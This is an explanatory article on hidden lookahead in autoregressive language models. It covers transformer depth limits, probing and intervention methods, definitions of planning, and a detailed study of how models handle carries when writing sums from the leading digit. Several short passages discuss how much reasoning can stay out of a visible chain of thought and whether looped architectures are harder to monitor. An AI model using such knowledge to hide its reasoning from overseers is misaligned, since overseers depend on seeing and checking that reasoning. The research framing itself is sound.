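# Output token order and hidden lookahead in autoregressive language models

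## How a language model writes, and what counts as looking ahead

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is the unit it reads and writes, and can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. The usual models are autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on all the tokens before it, and they cannot revise a token after writing it. This is usually harmless because what a sentence needs next depends mainly on the words it already has. But sometimes the required output puts a token before the work it depends on. Asked for 147 + 255, a model that answers at once must write the 4 of 402 before the 0 and the 2, although the hundreds digit is a 4 only because a carry runs from the units through the tens. A person adding on paper would start from the right and write the 4 last.

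The model can do the missing work internally before it writes the 4, or approximate it, or guess. Hidden lookahead is internal computation whose result concerns tokens after the one the model is currently writing. The amount a sum requires depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compared three models on addition. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, while Llama-3-8B writes "402" as a single token. Llama-3 therefore never has to choose the 4 before the other digits, but it has to produce the entire sum in one step.

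### Where information can travel

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's openly available models, has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer changes the vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, the model scores each position and the ones before it for relevance to that position, then uses the scores to mix information from them into its vector. The feed-forward stage then works on each position separately.

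After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This computation, from input to probabilities, is one forward pass. The software around the model then either takes the most probable token or samples one, drawing at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the next forward pass takes it as input. Because the token is selected outside the network, the selection affects the model's later computation only through that input.

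Two restrictions limit what information the model can use at each position. First, a position can't use anything from later positions, even inside the prompt. In "The capital of Texas is", nothing the model computes at "Texas" can draw on "is". Second, a layer can use only what lower layers have produced, at its own position or at earlier ones. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the second restriction looks odd during writing. Layer 20 at a new token can use what layer 19 computed at every earlier token, but not what layer 40 computed there, even though the model finished that computation before the new token began.

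In the sum, all six digits lie at or before the equals sign when the model has to write the 4, so its layers have the full input but only one pass to do the working. Suppose that layer 20 at the equals sign computes that the tens will carry. At the next position, where the model writes the 0, only layers 21 and above can read that result. Wang and colleagues call such states "depth-frozen" because no lower layer can process them further.

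Information from a model's upper layers can return to the bottom of the stack only through the token it writes. Wang and colleagues calculate that a token carries at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 18 bits for Gemma-3-27B's 262,208 tokens. The model's hidden state, by comparison, has 5,376 numbers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long enough series of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, must at some point pass through the text. This is why it helps a model to write out its reasoning before its final answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that with enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve problems that no single forward pass can.

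A single pass still involves a lot of computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound of 11,662 on the number of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that Gemma 3 27B can perform one after another between one token and the next at its maximum text length. The model may not be able to use all those steps, but a carry across three columns needs only a handful. If a model of that size gets the 4 wrong, a lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason. Training probably never led it to use its depth for carrying.

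Some recent designs loosen the restriction on layers. The full-bandwidth transformer feeds the top hidden state of one token into the bottom of the stack at the next, along with the token itself. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every layer read results from deeper layers at the previous token. Both are research models, with 1 billion and at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) respectively. There is less evidence about the large commercial systems. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computation graph of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. That would rule out hidden feedback that continues over many tokens. None of these designs lets a position read a token that does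 not exist yet, so they all still have the problem of the leading 4.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

A model can output a correct 4 by computing the carry or by guessing, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell which it did.

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from hidden states, such as the last digit of a sum from the states at the equals sign. High accuracy shows that the information is present there in a form the classifier can extract, but the model may not use it, and some of the accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, the control task, in which the experimenter gives words random labels. A probe that also does well on these is memorising words. Another check is to compare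 the probe with a guess based on how common each token is. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, and in all three models they tested, the probes did no better than such a guess. Hidden states evidently do not always contain distant tokens in a form that a linear probe can extract.

A model's hidden states can easily contain information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on tasks that did or did not require a given grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner example, using small models that work on nested brackets. Probes could read three variables from the hidden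 states: the depth of nesting, a distance, and the identity of the bracket that has to close next. Erasing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that has to close next ruined it.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene by changing its hidden states while it writes. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the average state over prompts of one kind, subtract the average over prompts of another kind, and add one and a half times the difference at a single token. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different prompt. If the later output then shifts towards what the other prompt would have produced, information at that position and layer can influence the output.

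Interventions can also mislead. A crude one may break the model, so that a word disappears only because the text has turned to nonsense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) labels such cases "can't say". Ma and Rui check for a related artefact, that any disturbance might produce the same shift, by patching in zeros or states from an unrelated sentence, and find that these do not produce it. Also, the hidden state at a word of the prompt carries the word itself, so altering that state may do no more than editing the prompt would. The model may do the relevant computation much later, when it attends back to that word. A null result rules out only the place tested, because the same information may be elsewhere.

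Transcoders require less of an idea of what to look for than probes, steering or patching do. A transcoder is an auxiliary model trained to reproduce the feed-forward stage of a layer using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers can then trace how strongly one feature raises another, and how strongly it raises the probability of a particular token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) rely on this method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and describe its limitations. The reproduction is imperfect and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. The tracing also holds the attention pattern fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended where it did. Finally, a feature's label is a person's interpretation of the texts that activate it most, so Hanna and Ameisen also switch features off or turn them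 up and observe how the output changes.

### From lookahead to planning

Planning is narrower than hidden lookahead. Hanna and Ameisen require two conditions for it. The first is forward planning, in which the model holds a representation of a word or idea that causes it to produce that word or idea later than the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the planned word or idea. A model meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an" instead of "a", and then to write "accountant".

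The conditions exclude some things that look like planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, yet the task requires no plan. Their other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well form a representation of "Austin" as early as "Texas", and if removing it stops the model from writing "Austin" later, that is forward planning. But predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital. The representation very likely plays no part in producing that word, so there is no backward planning and the case doesn't meet the definition.

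A task can require lookahead without requiring a plan, and addition is an example. A model that works out the carry before it writes the 4 has looked ahead, because the carry comes from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. But it need not have planned anything, because both the 4 and the 0 follow from the numbers in the question, and the model doesn't write the 4 to prepare for the 0.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a weaker criterion for planning in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They train probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict properties of the whole response, including its length, the animal a story will feature, and even the option the model will choose after explaining itself. Where a probe beats chance by a fair margin, they conclude that the model exhibits "response planning".

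Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. On Llama-3 (8B), which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the states from a different story. The other story's animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal usually stayed the same. They add that little of the wording before the animal is specific to it. For example, "a small, curious" could precede "fox" or almost anything else.

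This is good evidence that the readable information at that token does not determine which animal the model chooses. It is weaker evidence that the model has not yet chosen an animal, because the patch left the rest of the first story in place, and the model could work out the same animal again from there. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several features might together determine the animal. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who infers a plan from the probe, because the opening of a story may make some animals more likely than others, and a probe could use that even if the model has not yet chosen one.

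Even definitions of planning that require causal evidence can give different results. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning if it points to a later word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word. The changes in between don't have to make the later word easier to reach. When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the words leading up to it changed but made the new rhyme no easier to reach. A test that requires only a change in those words could count this as planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning only.

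Maar and colleagues measure whether the intervening words favour the goal. They find planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up, and call it universal. Hanna and Ameisen, who study the choice between "a" and "an", find that models succeed consistently only from 14 billion parameters. The studies use different tasks and different standards. Maar and colleagues ask whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the model reliably gets the word right. Hanna and Ameisen also find the beginnings of a planning mechanism at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

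## When an early token depends on later work

The question "147 + 255" determines all three digits of 402, so a model that has to write the 4 first has all the information it needs. But it doesn't yet have the carries that a person would work out while writing the other digits. By separating information from computation, probability theory shows that a model loses nothing in principle by writing in one order rather than another, and why a particular token takes far more computation to get right in some orders.

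### Any order gives the same probability

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For three tokens, the chain rule of probability reads

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". Nothing in the rule requires x₁ to stand first on the page. Starting from the end gives p(x₃) × p(x₂ | x₃) × p(x₁ | x₂, x₃), which has the same value. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training transformers to look ahead, stresses that the left-to-right product is only one of the possible factorizations.

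Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, use the example of the 81 expressions like 3 × 4 = 12, where each factor is between 1 and 9 and all the expressions are equally likely. If we read 3 × 4 = 12 from left to right, the first factor is 3 with probability 1/9, the second is 4 with probability 1/9, and the digits 1 and 2 follow with certainty, so the expression has probability 1/81. If we read it from right to left, the first digit is 2 with probability 12/81, because twelve of the 81 products end in 2. Four of those twelve have a 1 before the 2, one of those four has 4 as its second factor, and its first factor must be 3. Multiplying 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 also gives 1/81.

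The two orders require different work, though. Writing from the left only requires knowing that all factors are equally likely and multiplying once. From the right, the probability of the first digit written depends on how many of the 81 products end in it, which means going through the whole multiplication table before writing anything.

For text in general, too, the exact probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete texts that begin with it. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021) gives the probability of a later token as the total for all texts that begin with the tokens so far plus this one, divided by the total for all texts that begin with the tokens so far. With Gemma-3-27B's vocabulary, ten more tokens allow about 10⁵⁴ continuations. No model adds these up. Models estimate the probability directly,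 and how good the estimate can be depends on the text.

For some distributions, there is a shortcut to summing the probabilities of all texts with a given beginning. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses the fact that these texts form one unbroken block in alphabetical order. If there is a quick way to compute the total probability of everything up to a given point in that order, a single subtraction gives the probability of the block. Without such structure, there may be no shortcut. A left-to-right model has the same problem with questions about the end of a text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a certain length will end in the word "love". The model can score any one text quickly, but this probability is a sum over all texts of that length with that ending.

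### Factors first or product first

Suppose a document lists two prime numbers and then their product, such as 89, 97, 8633. The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them. If the product comes first, the line contains the same information, but anyone continuing it after 8633 has to factor that number. Factoring a four-digit number takes about a minute. If the product has several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply the primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product quickly.

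*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) formalizes this. A program can easily draw two random primes, multiply them, and print the product before the factors. An autoregressive model that matched the program's output could also complete the prompt "The prime factors of m are" for a given m, which would make it a fast factoring method. If no such method exists, then for long enough numbers, the statistical distance between the program's output and that of any efficient autoregressive model must be at least 0.99, where 1 would mean no overlap.

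The assumption that factoring is hard looks less safe than it did a year ago. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes speculation, so far without evidence, that factoring is no longer hard. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example, but it would not affect the work of Lin and colleagues, which starts from a different problem.

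Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the primes example on transformers. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. They then trained an identical model on the same strings in reverse, with the product first, then the larger prime, then the smaller. They measured loss in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what came next. A perfect predictor's loss would be 17.64 nats per string in either direction, which is the uncertainty in the random choice of two primes. The forward model's loss was 22.2 nats and the backward model's was about 30.

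Converting the losses back into probabilities shows where the models differ. The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible, then typically gave the correct product a probability of about 1 in 95, so it had learned to multiply only imperfectly. The backward model, given the whole product, typically gave the correct larger prime a probability of about 1 in 4,500. The best it could have done without the product was about 1 in 7,900, so seeing the product helped very little. Once it also had the larger prime, it gave the smaller one a probability of 98 per cent, which shows that it had learned to divide the product by a known prime but not to factor it.

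The difficulty of factoring alone does not explain this failure. These products have at most ten digits, so a short program could factor any of them almost instantly by trying the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The model had to do the equivalent in a single pass, and its training had to lead it to a method. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish dependencies that a model cannot represent from those it can represent but fails to learn. With numbers this small, either could be the cause.

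In ordinary text, direction matters much less. The backward version of the same model had a loss 0.76 per cent higher than the forward version on English and 2.65 per cent higher on French. The forward model did better in all eight languages of the main comparison, and its advantage tended to grow with model size and context length. At the smallest size, the backward model was slightly ahead in English. In 1951 Claude Shannon found a similar pattern in people, who scored only slightly worse at guessing the previous letter than the next one, although it felt much harder. An average over all tokens can still hide a few very hard ones, such as a leading digit or a verdict among hundreds of other tokens.

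### Easy to check, hard to begin

Lin and colleagues prove that the difference in difficulty between scoring a finished text and starting one can be as large as complexity theory allows. They use logical formulas such as (A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), where each variable is true or false. Setting the four variables to 1101 (true, true, false, true) makes this formula true. Each string in their artificial language is a formula followed by a setting that makes it true. Every other string has probability zero, and all valid settings for a given formula are equally likely.

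Scoring a complete string is quick because it only requires checking that the setting satisfies the formula. Computing the probability that the first symbol after the formula is a 1 can be as hard as solving the formula, because that probability is above zero only if some valid setting begins with a 1. To show this, we can take any formula F and build a larger one with an extra variable in front that acts as a switch. If the switch is 0, one fixed setting of the other variables makes the larger formula true, and if it is 1, the other variables have to satisfy F. The probability of a 1 after the larger formula is therefore above zero exactly when F has a solution. This means a fast way to compute next-token probabilities would also be a fast way to decide whether any given formula has a solution, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Solutions are easy to check, but nobody has published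 a fast general method for finding them.

Approximation does not help, because even an estimate within a constant factor would distinguish zero from a positive value. Lin and colleagues also extend the result to a language without zeros. A bigger model does not help either, unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems stay hard even for programs with a moderate amount of precomputed advice. Most theorists accept this assumption, though it is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The paper treats a model's trained parameters as precomputed advice.

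The theorem concerns the worst case as texts grow without limit, so it doesn't show that the language models people use must fail at any particular sum or rhyme. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, call such distributions artificial, although Eisner is also an author of the 2021 paper. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily scored languages behave this way. But the theorem does show that a model's ability to recognise a good answer doesn't guarantee that it can produce the answer's first token.

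### How many steps fit before the first token

These results allow the model any polynomial amount of time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately gets only a single forward pass. If each step in a chain of reasoning requires attending to the prompt again, each step uses a layer, so the number of layers limits the length of the chain. A longer prompt adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

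Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T on successive operations in Gemma 3 27B, where T is the length of the text in tokens. The bound depends on length only because attention adds up T numbers, which takes log₂ T rounds if they are added in pairs, then the resulting sums are added in pairs, and so on. At 1,024 tokens it is 11,522, and a text 128 times as long raises it by 140. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used an automatic counting tool and reports a figure of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens.

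Theorists have studied what transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise work showing that shallow Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, can reproduce any transformer of fixed depth. Depending on the assumptions, the depth of the circuit stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits that shallow cannot solve some problems that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing a series of actions with partly random outcomes to collect the most reward. These results also concern inputs that grow without limit. Experiments, such as those on path-finding, are needed to find out how many dependent steps a trained model manages in practice.

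A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output, and each pass counts as additional layers. This raises the limit on layers per token, but the limit still doesn't depend on the prompt. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a commentary on the news, treats a 32-layer model looped twice as no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model.

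In a recurrent network, each position receives a state directly from the previous position in the same layer, so the longest possible chain of sequential steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, an openly available model with a related kind of layer, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. Standard transformers limit the length of this chain however long the prompt is, but other language models may not.

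### What an early token demands

The early tokens discussed so far have had one right answer or one right probability, but many others are less constrained. After the prompt "147 + 255 =", the first digit of the answer must be 4. When a model begins a list with "Here are five reasons", nothing has determined the "five", but the model must then give exactly five reasons. When it writes "is" after "The capital of Texas", that word doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence at all.

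Outputs with similar wording can differ in whether an early token depends on later work. "Four months have thirty days: April, June, September and November" opens with a number, as the list of reasons does, but the calendar fixes this number, and a model that hasn't memorised it has to count the months before naming them. Similarly, a verdict that comes before its reasons is fixed if the question has a correct answer, and closer to a free choice if it is a matter of taste.

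Even when a model is free to choose how many reasons to list, the chain rule defines an exact probability for writing "five", which is the total probability of every five-item list that could follow. But a rough estimate does little harm here. A model that has learned how often people announce three, five or ten reasons can write one of these numbers and then supply that many items. Readers won't notice if its probability for "five" is off by a few percentage points, whereas a wrong leading digit makes the answer to a sum wrong.

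A model can respond to a real demand in several ways. It can do the whole computation in its hidden states, which for 147 + 255 means following the carry up to the hundreds. It can use a simpler method that is usually right, such as rounding to 150 + 250, which gives 400 and so a correct 4. The same rounding turns 147 + 252 into 400 as well, but that sum is 399. Or the model can guess. The hundreds digits add up to 3, and for random numbers a carry raises this to 4 in just under half of all cases, so a guess between 3 and 4 is right about half the time. All of these methods can produce a correct 4, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart needs sums like 147 + 252, where rounding and the full computation give different first digits.

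The model's remaining option is to commit to an early token and make the later text fit it. This works well for a list but not for a sum, where no choice of later digits can correct a wrong first digit. If a model writes "five reasons" but has only four good ones, it can split one in two or add a weak fifth. The finished list looks planned, even if the hidden states contained nothing about its items when the model wrote "five". A match between an early token and the later text is therefore poor evidence of lookahead when the model could have adjusted the later text to fit.

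Du and colleagues make a related distinction between planning ahead when making each choice and consulting a table or trained network that stores what planning would have found. Planning takes time whenever the model writes, while storage takes parameters and training. They also built a transformer that looks ahead explicitly. An ordinary model samples several possible continuations, and the new model attends to them before it predicts the next token. On strings derived from logical formulas, three layers plus one lookahead layer predicted 88.9 per cent of symbols correctly, against 87.5 per cent for three ordinary layers and 88.6 per cent for five. On some tasks, the benefit seemed to come from the extra computation rather than from the sampled continuations.

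### Weighted candidates, not a secret draw

If a model has already selected the five reasons before it writes "Here are five reasons", that selection can't be random in the standard design. The same text always produces the same probabilities for the next token, and chance enters only if the software samples a token from them.

Before the number appears, the hidden states can hold a set of weighted candidates, perhaps 0.5 for "three", 0.3 for "five" and 0.2 for "four". If this prompt is run a hundred times with ordinary sampling, about thirty runs will produce "five", although the hidden states just before the number are the same in every run. The runs first differ when the number is sampled, unlike two people who have secretly thought of different numbers and so differ before either speaks. No probe could therefore predict the number from these states more than half the time, because the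 most likely candidate comes up only that often.

If the weights are lopsided, with 0.99 on "five", for example, the prompt has effectively settled the choice, and nearly every run will produce "five". Earlier sampling can also affect the number. A reply that happens to begin with "Sure" may give the numbers different weights than one that begins with "Certainly", so chance can influence a later choice through words that are already visible.

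The program that printed a product ahead of its prime factors drew the primes at random, stored them, and printed their product. A forward pass cannot keep a hidden random choice like this, so an autoregressive model has to draw the digits of the product one by one, with the right probabilities, and then factor the result. Lin and colleagues show that their theorem does not apply to a model that can draw hidden symbols before the visible text, and that hidden symbols drawn after the text add no power. With a chain of thought, a model can instead draw the two primes in visible text, multiply them, and then give the product followed by the factors, which it only has to copy.

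## Adding numbers from the leading digit

Addition is a good test of hidden lookahead because researchers can choose where the carry starts. They can measure how far ahead a model computes by comparing sums where the carry starts one column away with sums where it starts two columns away.

### When the next column settles the carry

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units. In column i, let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in the question and cᵢ the carry that arrives from the column to its right. Nothing arrives in the units column, so c₀ = 0. Then

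Tᵢ = tᵢ + cᵢ,  sᵢ = Tᵢ mod 10,  cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋,

where sᵢ is the digit of the answer, "mod 10" keeps only the last digit of a number, and the half-brackets round down to a whole number.

For 147 + 255, the units give T₀ = 7 + 5 = 12, so s₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1. The tens give T₁ = 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so s₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1. The hundreds give T₂ = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402. The tens digits alone add up to 9, so there is a carry into the hundreds only because of the carry from the units.

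In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Either total carries a 1 into the hundreds, so a model could write the first 4 correctly without using the units digits.

When two numbers are added, a carry is never more than 1. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less therefore never produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. A column with a sum of 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Several such columns in a row form a chain, and the carry out of its left end depends on the first column to the right of the chain. With random digits, one column in ten has a sum of 9, so looking one column ahead is enough nine times out of ten.

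### A one-digit lookahead

Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models look exactly one column ahead. According to their rule, a model writing the digit of column i uses the digit sum of the next column, tᵢ₋₁, and ignores everything further right. It works out what that column would pass on if the smallest possible carry arrived there and if the largest possible carry did, then picks one of the two at random:

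predicted carry = ⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max) / 10⌋.

For two numbers, c_max is 1. In 147 + 293, both options for the carry are 1, so the rule gives the correct first digit. In 147 + 255, the options are 0 and 1, so the rule gives 3 half the time and 4 the other half.

Baeumel and colleagues got the idea from linear probes. They gave models sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the first digit of the answer. At every layer, they trained probes on 4,500 sums to predict each digit of the answer and tested them on another 500. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, the probes predicted the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

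This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. To write the 4 of 402, a model only needs to represent that 7 + 5 is at least 10, which it could do without representing the final 2. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) probed for carries directly in three-digit sums and detected them at all three places with nearly 100 per cent accuracy by layer 19.

The models' errors provide stronger evidence. Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums that differ in where the carry starts. The table gives the percentage of sums for which each model got the hundreds digit right.

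| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Carry from the units | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | below 9 | no | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | below 9 | yes | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | above 9 | no | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | no | 71 | 86 | 100 |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | yes | 77 | 81 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma are nearly perfect when the tens digits determine the carry, and make many errors when the tens digits add up to 9. The rule predicts this pattern, but it also predicts 50 per cent accuracy on the two hard sets, and both models do much better. A fixed guess about the carry can't explain this, because a model that always assumed no carry would get all of one set right and all of the other wrong. The models must have some information about the units digits when they write the hundreds digit, although it isn't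 reliable.

Baeumel and colleagues miss this partly because they calculate the rule's overall accuracy as if all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, were equally likely. The rule is always right for 18 of these sums and right half the time for a sum of 9, so they predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5) / 19, or 97.4 per cent. But of the 100 possible pairs of digits, only one adds up to 0, while ten add up to 9. With uniformly random digits, the rule is therefore right 90 + 10 × 0.5 = 95 per cent of the time.

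On 5,000 sums, Gemma got the first digit right 97.1 per cent of the time without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0 per cent with one. Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 per cent. Three of these four scores are clearly above the corrected figure of 95 per cent, as they should be if the models do better than a coin flip on the hard sums. Baeumel and colleagues compared the scores with 97.4 per cent instead and read them as a close match. Mistral's score without an example is the only one below 95 per cent. Its error rates in the table would account for only about 2.6 of the 5.4 points it lost, so about half of its errors probably came from sums that are easy under the rule.

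For the sums of two numbers in these experiments, the rule shows where the errors are, but it isn't an upper bound on performance. Baeumel and colleagues call it one, regardless of tokenization and size, in the version of their paper published in November 2025.

### A carry as a noisy quantity

A different account explains how a model could have partial information about the units. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that a model estimates how close the lower columns come to producing a carry. In 147 + 255, the digits to the right of the hundreds are 47 and 55, which add up to 102, or 1.02 hundreds. The whole part, 1, is the carry. For 147 + 293 the sum is 1.40 hundreds, which also carries 1, and for 147 + 252 it is 0.99, which gives no carry. If the estimate is slightly off, the model will still get the carry right at 1.40 but may get it wrong at 1.02 or 0.99.

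Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors in a digit were common when the true value was near a whole number and rare when it was midway between two. A curve based on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

If the same noise applied to 147 + 255, a model would miss the carry about 34 per cent of the time. Across all sums of two numbers whose tens digits add up to 9, it would get the hundreds digit right about 73 per cent of the time. That is within the range of Mistral's and Gemma's results on the hard sets, although Wen and colleagues measured the noise on a different model and a longer task. The noise account therefore explains where the errors occur and why there are fewer than guessing between two digits would produce.

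To locate the fault, Wen and colleagues also used two probes to read the column's digit sum and the incoming carry from the final layer, and replaced the model's digit whenever the probes implied a different one. This gave 86.7 per cent correct digits. The carry is evidently harder to get right than the digit sum, since replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, while doing the same for the digit sum raised it only to 90.5.

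Their evidence that the model uses this quantity is less convincing. They moved final-layer hidden states along the direction from "4 with a carry of 1" to "5 with a carry of 2", and the model's output shifted from 4 to 5. But at the final layer, this direction also includes the difference between the tokens "4" and "5", so the digit might change even if the model had no separate representation of the carry.

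A sum like 251 + 150 could distinguish the two accounts. Its tens digits add up to 10, so the one-column rule always gives the correct carry. But 51 and 50 add up to 101, just over the 100 needed to carry, so noise of the size Wen and colleagues measured would produce a wrong first digit about 42 per cent of the time.

### More numbers in the sum

Adding more numbers allows larger carries. With four numbers, the carry from the units can be as high as 3, so the tens digits alone don't determine the carry into the hundreds when their sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. The carry into the hundreds is 2 if the carry from the units is 0 or 1, and 3 if it is 2 or 3. Here the units add up to 21, so they carry 2 and the carry into the hundreds is 3.

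Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict from the rule that accuracy will fall from 97.4 per cent for two numbers to 87.8 for four, 66.4 for eight and 54.0 for eleven. With random digits, the correct predictions are 95, 85, 65 and 55 per cent. Without an example in the prompt, Mistral got the first digit right in 94.6, 79.2, 43.6 and 5.4 per cent of sums, and Gemma in 97.1, 83.4, 15.8 and 12.2 per cent. Adding one worked example improved accuracy, and Gemma then got the first digit right in 90.7 per cent of the four-number sums, above both predictions.

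Baeumel and colleagues take the decline as further evidence for a one-digit lookahead, and suspect that models have seen few sums of eight or more numbers in training. But one-digit lookahead alone can't account for the decline, because the predicted decline comes mostly from assuming a coin flip between two possible carries. A model that looked one column ahead could choose the likelier carry instead. For example, if the tens digits of four numbers add up to 29, any carry from the units raises the outgoing carry to 3, and four random units digits produce a carry 93 per cent of the time. Choosing the likelier option would give the right carry for 95 to 97 per cent of random sums of two to five numbers, and for more than 90 per cent of sums of eleven.

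The units digit requires no lookahead, because the model writes it last and no carry comes into it. Yet Mistral's accuracy on this digit fell from 95 per cent with two numbers to 64 per cent with four and 33 per cent with six. Gemma's fell from 98 per cent to 58 and 21. These models are bad at adding long columns of digits in any position, which probably explains much of what looks like a failure of lookahead.

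### Three digits in one token

Llama-3-8B got every sum in the two hard sets right. It writes 402 as a single token, and it can't give that token a higher probability than 302 or 392 unless it has computed all three digits. Baeumel and colleagues used probes to recover all three from its hidden state at the equals sign. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore carry from the units to the hundreds in one forward pass. Mistral and Gemma are similar in size, so model size probably doesn't explain their failures.

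Baeumel and colleagues tested whether Llama-3 also looks far ahead across a token boundary by giving it sums of two six-digit numbers, which it answers in two three-digit tokens. In 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156, the first token is 223 rather than 222 because the hundreds digits, 7 and 4, produce a carry. Llama-3 did well on such sums, where the carry comes from the first column after the token. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens. On sums like this, Llama-3's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply.

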